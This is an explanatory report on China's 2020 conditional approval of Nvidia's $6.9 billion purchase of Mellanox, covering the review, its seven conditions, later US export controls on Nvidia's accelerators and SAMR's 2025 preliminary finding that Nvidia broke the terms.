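# China's 2020 conditional approval of Nvidia's Mellanox acquisition

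## The merger and China's review, March 2019 to April 2020

On 16 April 2020 China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which reviews mergers and enforces competition law, allowed the American chip company Nvidia to buy Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, for $6.9 billion. The approval carried seven conditions, which last at least six years and remain in force until SAMR agrees to lift them. In September 2025 SAMR announced that it had preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken the conditions, as Chan reported in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (2025).

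### What the two companies sold

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Drawing an image requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once, and a chip that does this well is also good at molecular simulation and training AI models. Every server has a central processor (CPU), which can run any kind of program but is much less suited to this kind of parallel work. Data centres with a lot of parallel work therefore use GPUs as accelerators alongside the CPUs.

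Mellanox sold interconnect, the equipment that links servers. Its products included an adapter card for each server, switches to direct traffic, cables, and the software to run the equipment. Some products used Ethernet, the most common networking standard, which lets buyers combine adapters and switches from different makers. Others used InfiniBand, a specialised high-speed standard whose equipment customers nearly always buy as a complete system. InfiniBand's main advantage was low latency, meaning that a packet of data takes very little time to cross the network.

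A large cluster needs both GPUs and interconnect. A big simulation or training run is too large for one server, so it is spread over hundreds or thousands of machines that keep exchanging partial results, and a slow network leaves expensive accelerators idle. Buyers told the European Commission, which reviewed the merger separately in *Case M.9424* (2019), that ordinary Ethernet was inadequate for some of this work. GPUs and interconnect are complements, since the same customer buys both for the same machine. The two must work well together because adapters sometimes exchange data with GPUs directly.

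### Why the deal needed China's approval

Foreign companies must file a merger with the Chinese authority if their sales in China and worldwide pass set levels, as the competition-law specialist Wei Shilin explained to 倪 (2024), in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*. Other governments claim similar powers. Mellanox's turnover in the European Union was too small to trigger an EU review. The European Commission took the case only because Czechia, Germany and Hungary could each have examined the deal under national law and Nvidia asked for one review instead.

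SAMR can approve a deal outright, approve it with conditions, or prohibit it. It approves nearly all deals outright. In 2020 the agency reviewed 458 deals and attached conditions to four, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021). *2021 年反垄断盘点（中）*, by 解, 崔 and colleagues, reports 678 unconditional approvals, four conditional approvals and one prohibition for most of 2021.

From 2016 to 2020, China imposed conditions in six of 72 semiconductor merger cases (roughly 8%), compared with 22 of 2,147 across all industries (roughly 1%), according to SAMR's annual enforcement report, *中国反垄断年度执法报告（2020）* (2021). These rates alone gave Nvidia reason to expect a hard review.

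### A year of review

Nvidia announced on 11 March 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $125 a share in cash, according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China’s Antitrust Authority* (2020). SAMR received the Chinese filing on 24 April 2019, according to its notice, and Global Times' *China’s top market regulator launches probe into Nvidia over suspected breach* repeats that date, though the law firm Akin Gump gives 21 April. SAMR formally accepted the filing only on 15 August, and the nearly four months before that did not count towards any deadline.

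Once SAMR accepted a filing, China's Anti-Monopoly Law gave it 30 days for a first phase of review, 90 for a second, and up to 60 for an extension. The maximum of 180 days would have ended around 11 February 2020. On 9 February the companies withdrew their filing, with SAMR's agreement. SAMR then accepted a new filing of the same deal, which restarted the review period. According to Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), this happened on 12 February, though SAMR's annual report gives the date as 11 February.

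If SAMR lets the deadline pass without a decision, the law allows the companies to complete their merger. An agency that still has objections on the last day must therefore either forbid the deal or lose control of it. Withdrawing and refiling the case avoids that choice, and companies that hope for approval have good reason to cooperate. The American company Danaher withdrew and refiled in December 2019 during the review of its purchase of a biopharmaceutical business from General Electric. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners (2020) found that the four deals SAMR cleared with conditions in 2019 took 373 days on average, and that all four exceeded the statutory maximum of 180 days.

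Nvidia had its own deadline of 10 June 2020, the merger agreement's extended cut-off date. According to Akin Gump, China's approval was the only one outstanding after the European clearance of 19 December 2019. The companies and SAMR exchanged drafts of the conditions for months. The companies submitted their final offer on 10 April, SAMR approved the deal on 16 April, and Nvidia completed the purchase on 27 April.

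### From market shares to feared conduct

SAMR looked at five product markets and found a risk to competition in three. Its estimates of the companies' shares, as Akin Gump reported them, were these:

| Product | Seller | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated interconnect equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

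Nvidia and Mellanox did not compete, so the merger would not increase any of these shares. SAMR relied on a theory of conglomerate effects rather than the more usual concern that a merger removes a competitor. Under this theory, a company with a strong position in one product can use it to win sales of a second product that the same customers need. Nvidia was close to a monopoly in accelerators and Mellanox held more than four-fifths of China's dedicated interconnect market, so the merged company could use either product to win sales of the other.

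Tying is the simplest way for the merged company to push customers to buy both Nvidia and Mellanox products. A Chinese data-centre operator with no real substitute for Nvidia's accelerators might have to buy Mellanox adapters too, even if it preferred a rival's. The company might also refuse to supply customers who wanted to mix brands. Both practices are fairly easy to spot because they show up in contracts and lost orders.

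Degraded compatibility is harder to detect. The merged company could keep selling Mellanox equipment to everyone but make it work slightly worse with other companies' accelerators, or make Nvidia's accelerators work slightly worse on other companies' networks. Customers would then gradually switch to using Nvidia for both because the combination seemed technically better.

SAMR's remaining concern was the confidentiality of competitors' technical information. Makers of accelerators and makers of interconnect have to share technical details to make their hardware work together, often before a product is on sale. After the merger, a company designing an accelerator to compete with Nvidia's would be giving those details to a part of Nvidia.

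SAMR concluded that the merged company would have the ability and motive to act in these ways. It also judged the barriers to entry too high for a new competitor to emerge soon and constrain the company. The conditions SAMR imposed in April 2020 correspond almost one-to-one with these concerns.

### Why Europe reached a different result

The European Commission worked from much the same facts. It put Nvidia at 90–100% of data-centre GPUs worldwide in 2018, and Mellanox at 60–70% of high-performance networks and the same share of Ethernet adapters running at 25 gigabits a second or more. AMD and Intel, which were trying to break into Nvidia's market, had both complained that the merger could shut them out. The Commission nonetheless cleared the deal without conditions, after asking whether the merged company could exclude rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would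 suffer.

The regulator first considered whether Nvidia could use Mellanox's products to keep AMD and Intel out of the GPU market. It largely agreed with the complainants about InfiniBand. Most buyers had no credible alternative and would have none for two or three years, so Mellanox probably had enough power to influence which GPU they chose. The regulator thought Mellanox lacked this power in fast Ethernet adapters, because Broadcom, Intel and others already sold acceptable substitutes.

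The deciding factor was how few GPUs depended on InfiniBand. Nvidia and Mellanox matched their sales records customer by customer to estimate how much of Nvidia's data-centre GPU revenue came from servers that also used InfiniBand. The Commission repeated the calculation with assumptions less favourable to the companies. The published figure is only a range, 0–30%, and even with fast Ethernet adapters included, the worst case was no more than 40%. At least 60% of a market that AMD expected to be worth $12 billion by 2021 would therefore stay open to AMD and Intel. The Commission thought this was enough for both to reach a viable size.

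The Commission was less sure about the separate forms of misconduct. It could not rule out that Nvidia could impose a tie by contract. Sabotaging compatibility looked difficult, since GPUs and adapters communicate over PCIe, an open standard that nearly all server CPUs rely on, and Mellanox's software was open source, so outsiders could inspect it. The Commission left open whether Nvidia would be able to do these things and based its conclusion on whether Nvidia would have an incentive to do them.

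Nvidia earned far more per server from GPUs than Mellanox did from InfiniBand, so tying the two products would have been profitable if it won extra GPU sales and rivals did not retaliate. The Commission thought the threat of retaliation from Intel and AMD would deter Nvidia. Together they made 97% of server CPUs, and Nvidia needed advance information and early samples from both to keep its products compatible. Intel denied having this leverage. It argued that PCIe required little exchange of information and that competition from AMD and Arm gave it no reason to withhold anything from Mellanox, but the Commission preferred Nvidia's account.

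It also made an economic argument about the customers who did depend on InfiniBand. A seller with power over them can charge them more for InfiniBand. Forcing them to take an unwanted GPU would reduce what they were willing to pay for the pair, so tying the two products makes sense only if it weakens rival GPU makers. The Commission had already found that it would not weaken them.

The opposite danger, that Nvidia would use its GPUs to drive out other makers of interconnect, is clearest from China's market shares. In assessing it, the Commission relied heavily on a forecast of competition from AMD and Intel. AMD's share of data-centre GPUs had almost tripled in two years, though only to between 5% and 10%, and Intel planned to enter in 2021. AMD had won a place in Frontier and Intel in Aurora, both giant American supercomputers. Most of the companies that responded to the Commission said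 that software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, was a significant obstacle to switching. The Commission replied that AMD and Intel were building tools to get around it.

Its argument about incentive was stronger in this direction. Most of the profit in a server came from the GPU, so Nvidia would be risking the larger sale to win the smaller one. In addition, one of Mellanox's main rivals, Cray, belonged to the server maker HPE, a large buyer of Nvidia's GPUs that could remove them from its approved list.

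SAMR and the European Commission agreed that the companies were powerful but disagreed about the likely consequences, partly because they applied different legal tests. SAMR needed only to find that the merger "has or may have" the effect of restricting competition, while the Commission asked whether it would significantly impede competition and treated conglomerate mergers as harmless in most circumstances. Geography also explains some of the difference. Both defined the markets as worldwide, but SAMR also weighed the effect inside China, where Mellanox's position in dedicated interconnect was far stronger. Akin Gump noted that SAMR had also been more willing than other major authorities to use conglomerate theories. SAMR's concerns were not necessarily a pretext, because the European clearance depended on new competitors arriving on time, and a more cautious regulator could reasonably have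 declined to count on that.

### The Qualcomm precedent

Many observers had expected politics to decide the outcome of China's review. The United States and China were in a trade war, and China had recently stopped an American chip company's merger without forbidding it. Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, agreed in 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch chip company. China reviewed the deal for about 18 months without approving it, and Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in July 2018. Delay alone can end a deal that has a cut-off date, so Nvidia's withdrawal and refiling in February 2020 looked ominous.

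Lawyers who followed SAMR disagreed about how political it had become. Fangda Partners, reviewing 2019, saw no sign of a political turn in Chinese merger control. Akin Gump called the Nvidia deal politically sensitive and thought the approval came sooner than many in the industry had expected. It suggested three reasons: SAMR was speeding up reviews in important industries during the pandemic; Nvidia had made a strong offer early to avoid long negotiations under lockdown; and, most important in its view, China wanted to appear a "responsible big country" open to international business. These are informed guesses, but the second fits the dates well, since SAMR approved the deal six days after receiving Nvidia's final offer.

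## The seven conditions of April 2020

Nvidia and Mellanox proposed the conditions, which bound both companies and the merged business once SAMR accepted them. Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) reported that two of the seven were confidential. The five that SAMR published all govern Nvidia's conduct, and none requires it to sell a business. A company can usually complete a sale quickly, but conduct rules create legal duties that last long after the merger closes, as Mondaq's *NVIDIA Antitrust Violation Finding in China Signals Rising Global Enforcement Risks* points out.

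### Separate sale and fair supply

The first condition prohibits tying. According to SAMR's Chinese text, as 倪 reproduced it, Nvidia may not in any way force customers in China to buy its GPU accelerators and Mellanox's high-speed interconnect together, or attach other unreasonable terms to a sale. It may not hinder customers from buying or using either product alone, or give those who buy only one worse service, prices or software functions.

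This prohibits much more than explicit ties in a contract. Suppose Nvidia charged $1,000 for an adapter alone and $800 to anyone who also bought its accelerators. Nobody would have to buy both, but a customer who wanted only the adapter would pay $200 more, which looks like the price discrimination that SAMR ruled out. The mention of software functions also covers the subtler tactic of selling everyone the same adapter but enabling its best features only when it is used with Nvidia accelerators.

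A senior executive at a cloud company told Caixin that forced bundling was not a great concern, because both businesses were doing well. The executive expected price negotiations to become harder, since Nvidia bargained aggressively and Mellanox did not, and said that big customers such as Alibaba and Huawei would dislike the deal.

The second condition comes closer to addressing that worry, though its main purpose is to stop the merged company from refusing to supply customers who mix brands. Nvidia must keep selling China its accelerators, Mellanox's high-speed interconnect, and the related software and accessories on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China* (Bai, Man and Yan, 2022) lists the requirements. Nvidia must honour existing contracts. It may not discriminate in price, delivery or after-sales service, and it may not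 refuse, restrict or delay supply. Its service must be at least as good as before the merger. It must also let customers, distributors and server makers build up stockpiles.

There is no formula for setting prices under these duties. Bai and colleagues, who practise at the law firm Clifford Chance, infer that SAMR judges FRAND terms by comparing them with what customers received before the merger and what similar customers receive now. SAMR has sometimes been more precise. When the Korean memory maker SK Hynix bought Intel's storage-drive business in 2021, SAMR capped the prices of two kinds of drive at their average over the previous 24 months, with an allowance for inflation and input costs.

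Neither Bai and colleagues nor Akin Gump reports a cap on Nvidia's prices. Nvidia could therefore raise prices for all its Chinese customers without discriminating among them. To challenge the increase, SAMR would have to argue that the new price was itself unfair or unreasonable, which is especially difficult for a new accelerator with no close predecessor.

### Compatibility and open software

The third condition requires Nvidia to maintain interoperability, meaning that both its own products and Mellanox's must work properly with other companies' products, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). Nvidia's accelerators must keep working with other companies' networking equipment, which protects makers of interconnect from Nvidia's near-monopoly in accelerators. Mellanox's equipment must also keep working with other companies'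 accelerators, which protects AMD, Intel and Chinese chip designers from Mellanox's strength in networking. The condition addresses SAMR's fear that Nvidia would quietly degrade compatibility.

Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) reports that Mellanox must give competitors the relevant information within 90 days of offering a new product, a deadline that neither law firm's summary mentions. If the report is right, the deadline makes the duty more useful to accelerator makers, who cannot write and test software for an adapter without its technical details. It would also allow Nvidia's own accelerators a lead of up to three months.

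SAMR's fourth condition covers two kinds of communication software library that Mellanox supplied. These libraries move data between the servers in a cluster. Programmers rely on them and rarely write their own instructions for each network adapter.

Point-to-point software carries messages between running programs, choosing a route and making sure the data arrives. If the software supports an accelerator well, the adapter can read data directly from that accelerator's memory. Otherwise the server may first have to copy the data into its main memory, which takes time.

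Collective communication software coordinates exchanges among a group of machines. In AI training, for example, 1,000 accelerators might each calculate adjustments to the same model from different data, and each then needs the sum of all the adjustments. If every accelerator sent its full set to all the others, the network would carry 999,000 sets. Collective software can instead arrange the accelerators in a ring and pass partial sums around it in small pieces. Each accelerator then sends slightly less than two sets' worth of data, or about 2,000 sets in total. A poor routine for this step can delay the entire cluster.

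Nvidia must keep Mellanox's commitment to release both kinds of software as open source, which lets anyone read, change and reuse the code. *China Signs Off on Nvidia’s USD6.9 Billion Mellanox Deal* (Qian, 2020) describes this duty as covering the software in Mellanox's devices generally, but Akin Gump limits it to these two kinds.

Open code gives Nvidia's rivals a practical defence against degraded compatibility. If Nvidia neglected support for an AMD accelerator, AMD's engineers could find the problem and write a fix. The European Commission had also counted on this openness but cleared the deal unconditionally, whereas SAMR required Nvidia to keep the code open.

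### Rivals' secrets

The fifth condition addresses SAMR's concern about competitors' technical information. It requires Nvidia to protect the confidential information of other accelerator and interconnect makers through measures SAMR specified, including signing confidentiality agreements with them, storing their information separately and training staff.

Nvidia must also keep its accelerator staff completely separate from its interconnect staff, and the two groups may not exchange confidential information. Akin Gump thought this rule not only protected secrets but in effect made the interconnect business operationally independent, much as a formal order to hold the two businesses separate would have.

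That rule is in tension with the commercial case for the merger. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Qian that buying Mellanox would let Nvidia offer customers tailored solutions, and designing such systems is easier when engineers on both sides can talk freely. How much the rule constrains Nvidia depends on what counts as confidential information, which the published summaries do not explain.

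Chinese regulators had used confidentiality conditions before, first in the General Motors/Delphi merger of 2009. These conditions then largely disappeared until 2017, when regulators included one in their approval of Broadcom's purchase of Brocade, a maker of storage-networking equipment. The law firm Akin Gump expected them to become routine in technology mergers.

### An example: a server maker that mixes brands

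SAMR had in mind customers such as a Chinese server maker that needs Mellanox's InfiniBand adapters and switches to build a cluster but would rather use AMD's accelerators than Nvidia's.

Before AMD's new accelerator goes on sale, AMD has to show Mellanox's engineers how the chip handles memory so that Mellanox's adapter can exchange data with it directly. The fifth condition bars those engineers from passing the details to the Nvidia team designing a competing accelerator. Without it, AMD might share less information or share it later, and a server maker using both companies' parts would get a worse product.

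The first condition bars Nvidia from requiring a server maker that orders Mellanox networking equipment to buy Nvidia accelerators as well, or from charging it more if it does not. The second requires Nvidia to keep supplying the server maker, with the same delivery times and support as comparable customers, so Nvidia cannot punish it by delaying its orders. A long delay could be as damaging as a refusal, because a data-centre operator with a building ready to fill would probably buy from someone else.

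Once the cluster is running, the third condition requires the adapters to keep working properly with AMD's accelerators. If performance drops after a software update, the server maker can complain, and AMD can inspect the open-source communication code to see what changed. Engineers may be able to fix the fault long before a regulator decides whether the fault breached the condition.

The published conditions, as the law firms summarise them, do not require Nvidia to make CUDA, its programming system, work on other companies' chips. A server maker can connect AMD's accelerators to a Mellanox network, but its customers may still have to rewrite software before they can use those accelerators.

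### The two secret conditions

SAMR published the sixth and seventh conditions only as "confidential information". According to Akin Gump, neither SAMR nor the Ministry of Commerce, which reviewed mergers before it, had ever published a decision with redactions.

In May 2020, Akin Gump guessed that SAMR had withheld the text for national security reasons, since some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military contracts or connections. The firm also thought that part of the redacted text might require Nvidia to keep the two companies' research and development separate. Earlier drafts were rumoured to include such a requirement, but Akin Gump said the rumour was unsubstantiated. The separate teams in the fifth condition already have some of the same effect.

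In December 2026 the US lawmaker John Moolenaar said that Nvidia had agreed to keep critical technology outside the United States to win approval, but Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval*).

The secrecy also makes the two conditions harder to enforce, because customers and competitors cannot recognise or report a breach of terms they have never seen.

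### Preparing for export controls

Chinese buyers also worried in 2020 that the US government might restrict sales of Mellanox equipment to China once an American company owned Mellanox. A semiconductor expert in the United States told Caixin that the effect would probably be small because Mellanox developed its technology in Israel.

Akin Gump thought two of the public conditions partly responded to this worry: the right to stockpile, which SAMR had never required before, and the commitment to open-source software, which was uncommon in its earlier decisions. Neither would stop Washington from banning sales, but both would soften the effect. A customer with spare accelerators and adapters could keep building for a while, and anyone who had downloaded the communication software could keep using and improving it.

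How much the stockpile would help depends on its exact terms, which the two law firms describe differently. Akin Gump refers to stockpiling "for a period of up to one year", which could mean either how long customers had to buy or how long the stock should last. Bai and colleagues read the condition as meaning enough equipment for a year's consumption. That would help customers more, because a one-year buying period starting at the approval would have ended in April 2021. Either way, customers would have to pay in advance and accept that some equipment might be outdated before they used it.

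Bai and colleagues doubted that the stockpiling term would set much of a precedent, because they saw it as a product of particular national economic concerns and pressure from interested parties. They thought that SAMR uses FRAND conditions partly to protect China's economic development, and that the Chinese companies it consults can use the review to seek better terms for themselves.

These terms do not specify what Nvidia must do if US law forbids a sale that SAMR's second condition requires. An exception for supply that foreign law prohibits would resolve the conflict, but none appears in the summaries by Akin Gump and by Bai and colleagues, or in the account of SAMR's notice in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025).

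None of the three mentions such an exception, which is some evidence that there isn't one, particularly in Akin Gump's case, since it was writing about export controls and had good reason to mention one. But the full notice could contain a qualification that all three left out, and so could either of the secret conditions. MLex's *Nvidia's bid to buy Mellanox cleared in China with conditions (English version)* (2020) offers subscribers a translation of the decision, but the openly available English accounts are summaries.

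SAMR has written exceptions into other approvals. A month after the Nvidia decision, it allowed the German car-parts maker ZF to buy Wabco, which made controllers for automated truck gearboxes. ZF had to accept reasonable requests from Chinese customers to develop such controllers unless it had a valid reason to refuse. In a later case, the grain trader Bunge had to supply China with soybeans, barley and rapeseed on FRAND terms. In a global crop shortage, it had to tell SAMR promptly and use its best endeavours to keep supplying, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. A similar clause for Nvidia would have made its position under export controls much clearer.

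### How typical the conditions were

The core of the package was ordinary by Chinese standards. Bai and colleagues counted ten conditional approvals between January 2020 and early 2022, seven of which included FRAND conditions. Six of those seven involved the semiconductor industry.

The closest parallel is AMD's purchase of Xilinx, which SAMR approved in January 2022. AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in accelerators, and Xilinx made FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after buying them. SAMR again relied on a theory of conglomerate effects. According to the law firm Ashurst, its conditions allowed customers to buy the products individually, required supply on FRAND terms and guaranteed interoperability.

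AMD had to keep its prices and delivery times in China at least as favourable as before the merger and maintain its investment in research there. These terms do not appear among Nvidia's public conditions. Nvidia instead accepted the stockpiling and open-source terms. SAMR appears to have started from a common template and added what it or Chinese industry wanted from each company.

### Who checks that Nvidia complies

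SAMR may supervise Nvidia itself or through a monitoring trustee, an outside firm that tracks a company's compliance. Bai and colleagues found that in practice SAMR always delegated supervision of FRAND conditions to trustees. If Nvidia fails to comply, SAMR can act under the Anti-Monopoly Law.

The trustees are usually law or accounting firms. Bai and colleagues argue that these firms are good at overseeing the sale of a business but poorly equipped to judge whether two semiconductor contracts are equivalent or whether a price is reasonable. They think SAMR also lacks the expertise and staff to monitor supply terms after a merger.

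Compatibility is probably even harder to supervise. If a software update made Mellanox adapters 5% slower with AMD accelerators, the cause could be sabotage, an ordinary bug or a decision to spend engineers' time on more popular hardware. A trustee could read every contract without learning of the problem, and would need a test cluster and skilled engineers to work out the cause. The competition-law specialist Wei Shilin made a similar point to Ni, saying that technology companies are difficult to supervise and that this left Nvidia considerable room in how it carried out its promises.

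Customers and competitors are the first to notice late deliveries and slow networks, so their complaints can fill part of the gap. Some complaints have led to Chinese investigations in other cases, but Bai and colleagues criticise SAMR for giving complainants no formal procedure. The European Commission sometimes provides one. Under its approval of the Swedish telecoms company Telia's purchase of the broadcaster Bonnier, a third party that suspected a breach could write to Telia and send the trustee a copy. If talks failed even after the trustee had proposed a solution, the third party could go to arbitration, and Telia had to honour any existing contract with it in the meantime.

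A Chinese server maker has no comparable route. It can report Nvidia to the trustee or SAMR, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it cannot easily replace.

### Six years or longer

Nvidia had to wait six years before it could ask SAMR to remove any of the conditions. It may then apply, and SAMR decides based on competition in the market. Wallstreetcn reports that the companies must keep complying unless SAMR lifts the conditions.

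Akin Gump compared the length of Nvidia's conditions with those in the 21 deals that Chinese regulators had approved with conditions over the previous five years. In 18 of them, the conditions ran for two to five years. The exceptions were Nvidia's deal and two with ten-year terms, Broadcom/Brocade and a merger of the aluminium producers Novelis and Aleris. The firm attributed the longer terms in the two technology deals to high barriers to entry. SAMR had noted in its Nvidia decision that newcomers needed a lot of time and money for research and trial production, so a short term might have ended before any serious competitor arrived.

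Nvidia became eligible to apply for release in April 2026, and the conditions still bound it that December.

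## Export controls, the investigation and the preliminary finding, 2022 to September 2025

The US government began restricting which accelerators Nvidia could sell to China a little over two years after the conditions took effect. Exporters needed a licence from the Commerce Department to ship a controlled chip, so the requirement worked as a ban unless the department granted one.

### Three rounds of controls

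In August 2022 the US government imposed this requirement on the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's two strongest accelerators, and on any system or circuit board containing them, according to the company's August 2026 quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026). Kahn (2025), in *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*, dates the first controls to October 2022, when the Commerce Department published general rules.

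Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. It computed as fast as the A100, but its link to other accelerators carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The slower link hardly matters for a job that fits on one chip, but it slows down a large training run. The link is Nvidia's own NVLink, not Mellanox equipment. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar substitute for the H100.

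In October 2023 the US government changed the rules so that a chip could need a licence because of its processing power alone, and slowing down the link was no longer enough to avoid this. The A800 and H800 now needed licences, as did several lesser products, including the L40S accelerator and the RTX 4090 gaming card. The rules also covered sales to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, so a Chinese cloud company could not avoid them by building its data centre abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with far less processing power than the H100.

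Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company that it needed one for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, and it matters a great deal for running AI models that have already been trained. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. Kahn reports that in July the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 on condition that Nvidia pay the government 15% of the revenue.

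| Date | What Nvidia could no longer sell to China without a licence | What it offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | A100, H100 and systems containing them | A800, then H800 |
| October 2023 | A800, H800, L4, L40, L40S, RTX 4090 and others | H20 |
| April 2025 | H20 and chips with similar bandwidth | No equivalent data-centre chip; Washington agreed in July to license the H20 |

Chinese customers therefore got a weaker product than customers in most other countries for almost the whole period, as the US government intended. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips. According to Engadget's *China says NVIDIA's Mellanox acquisition violated antitrust law*, Chinese officials reportedly took offence.

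### SAMR opens a case

On 9 December 2024 SAMR announced on its WeChat account that it was investigating Nvidia. It suspected the company of violating the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision, according to Global Times. Wei Shilin, the competition-law specialist, told 倪 the same day that it was not yet clear which condition SAMR thought Nvidia had broken. Wei suggested that the monitoring trustee might have found a problem, or that SAMR might have found one in its routine checks.

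A week earlier, the US government had announced new controls that restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, according to Lim (2024), in *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’*. This is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI accelerator, and the controls applied whether or not an American company had made it. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and other metals used to make chips. Several state-backed industry associations, representing more than 6,000 companies, said without giving details that American chips were no longer safe and urged companies to buy Chinese ones.

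Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% on the day of SAMR's announcement. A spokesperson told Lim that the company "wins on merit", that customers could choose whatever solution suited them best, and that Nvidia honoured its commitments everywhere it did business. This reply sounds like an answer to an accusation of tying and does not mention export controls.

### The finding of 15 September 2025

Nine months later SAMR published a one-sentence preliminary finding. It stated that Nvidia "has violated the Anti-Monopoly Law", as translated in Inquirer's *China says Nvidia 'violated' antitrust law*, and that the agency would investigate further. SAMR also accused Nvidia of violating the 2020 decision, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025).

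SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken or how, and it announced no penalty. In its short report, Xinhua, the state news agency, restated the competition concerns from the 2020 review but did not describe Nvidia's conduct since then.

The announcement came as American and Chinese officials began a second day of trade talks in Madrid. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the two sides. The main subjects were tariffs and the ownership of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which needed a deal by a deadline that week to keep running in the United States. A tariff truce between the two countries was due to expire in November.

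Two days before the finding, China's Ministry of Commerce opened two other cases about chips. One was an anti-dumping investigation into simple analogue chips of the kind Texas Instruments makes. The other, Chan reported, examined whether US measures against China's chip industry were discriminatory.

Bessent said the two sides had discussed the poor timing of the Nvidia investigation, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The talks still produced a framework agreement on TikTok.

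The *Financial Times* reported that SAMR had delayed releasing the finding to gain leverage in the Madrid talks, according to Digital Watch's *China's market watchdog finds Nvidia violated antitrust law*. Engadget, which attributes what appears to be the same report to the "Financial Post", adds that SAMR had reached its conclusion several weeks earlier. The claim depends on unnamed sources. If it is right, someone in the Chinese government timed the release for the talks, but SAMR did not invent the finding for them.

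### What Nvidia says SAMR found

Nvidia responded quite differently than it had in December. It said it obeyed the law in every respect and would keep working with the authorities while they assessed how export controls were affecting competition, Calcalist reported. SAMR had not mentioned export controls in its one-sentence notice.

In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia told investors that US export controls had required it to offer "degraded products" to the Chinese market. It said SAMR had preliminarily found that this compliance with US law "discriminated unfairly" against customers in China and therefore violated the terms of the Mellanox approval. Nvidia also disclosed that Chinese regulators had asked about its sales, its efforts to supply China and whether it had kept its Mellanox commitments.

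Nvidia is the only known source for this theory of the case. Its filing describes the theory as part of SAMR's published finding, but the published sentence does not contain it. Nvidia probably learned of it through its dealings with the agency.

There are good reasons to take Nvidia's account seriously. As the party under investigation, Nvidia should know what SAMR has asked about, and a company that misleads investors about a material legal risk can face lawsuits and penalties in the United States. But the account also suits Nvidia, because it presents the company as caught between two governments and at fault only for obeying one of them. If SAMR were also investigating conduct that would make Nvidia look worse, such as tying or slow delivery, the account could leave it out.

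### Which condition fits the theory

If Nvidia's account is accurate, the public condition that fits best is the second, which requires Nvidia to keep supplying China on FRAND terms. This is an inference, since SAMR has not named a condition. The ban on tying also mentions discrimination, but it protects customers who buy only one of the two products from being treated worse than those who buy both, and the A800 was equally slow for both groups. The interoperability condition covers how Nvidia's products work with other companies' hardware, which a slower link between two Nvidia chips does not affect.

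Even the supply condition is an imperfect match, because the kinds of discrimination that Bai and colleagues list in their summary do not include differences in product quality. The ban on refusing or restricting supply fits more simply, because Chinese customers wanted A100s and H100s and Nvidia stopped selling them. SAMR could have a stronger case on refusal than on the discrimination theory that Nvidia describes.

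Whether the export controls caused a breach also depends on which products the duty covers. SAMR presumably meant it to include new models, because Nvidia replaces its accelerators every two years or so and a supply duty lasting at least six years would otherwise achieve little. If the duty covered only products on sale when SAMR approved the deal in April 2020, none of the three rounds of controls would have caused a breach, because Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020 and the other controlled accelerators later.

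Another possibility is that Nvidia breached one of the two conditions SAMR never published. SAMR accused Nvidia of violating the 2020 decision as a whole, and a breach of a secret condition would explain why SAMR named no specific condition. According to *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox Deal* (Kim, 2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had made a "nonpublic" agreement with China over Mellanox. Citing Chinese corporate and government filings, CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) reports that a secret agreement from 2020 helped state-controlled companies get round US export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. If that is true, some Chinese buyers benefited more from the 2020 deal than the public conditions suggest, which complicates the view that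 Nvidia simply left China short.

### The case that Nvidia broke its promise

SAMR's best argument is that the supply duty, as the public summaries describe it, makes no exception for foreign law. Nvidia promised to supply its products and to do so without discriminating, not merely to try. SAMR could have written a softer duty, as it later did for the grain trader Bunge. On a literal reading, any failure to supply is a breach, and the reason for it affects only how serious the breach is.

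Nvidia could also see the risk when it accepted the terms. The two countries were already in a trade war, and in May 2019 the US government had restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, one of China's biggest technology companies. Chinese buyers were openly worried that Mellanox's products would be restricted next. A company that makes an unqualified promise in these circumstances, in return for a $6.9 billion acquisition, has arguably accepted the risk that its own government will prevent it from keeping that promise.

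The right to stockpile weakens this argument. If that right was partly a response to the fear of US restrictions, as Akin Gump said, then SAMR foresaw that supply might stop and let customers buy ahead. That suggests SAMR did not expect Nvidia to keep selling in defiance of an American ban.

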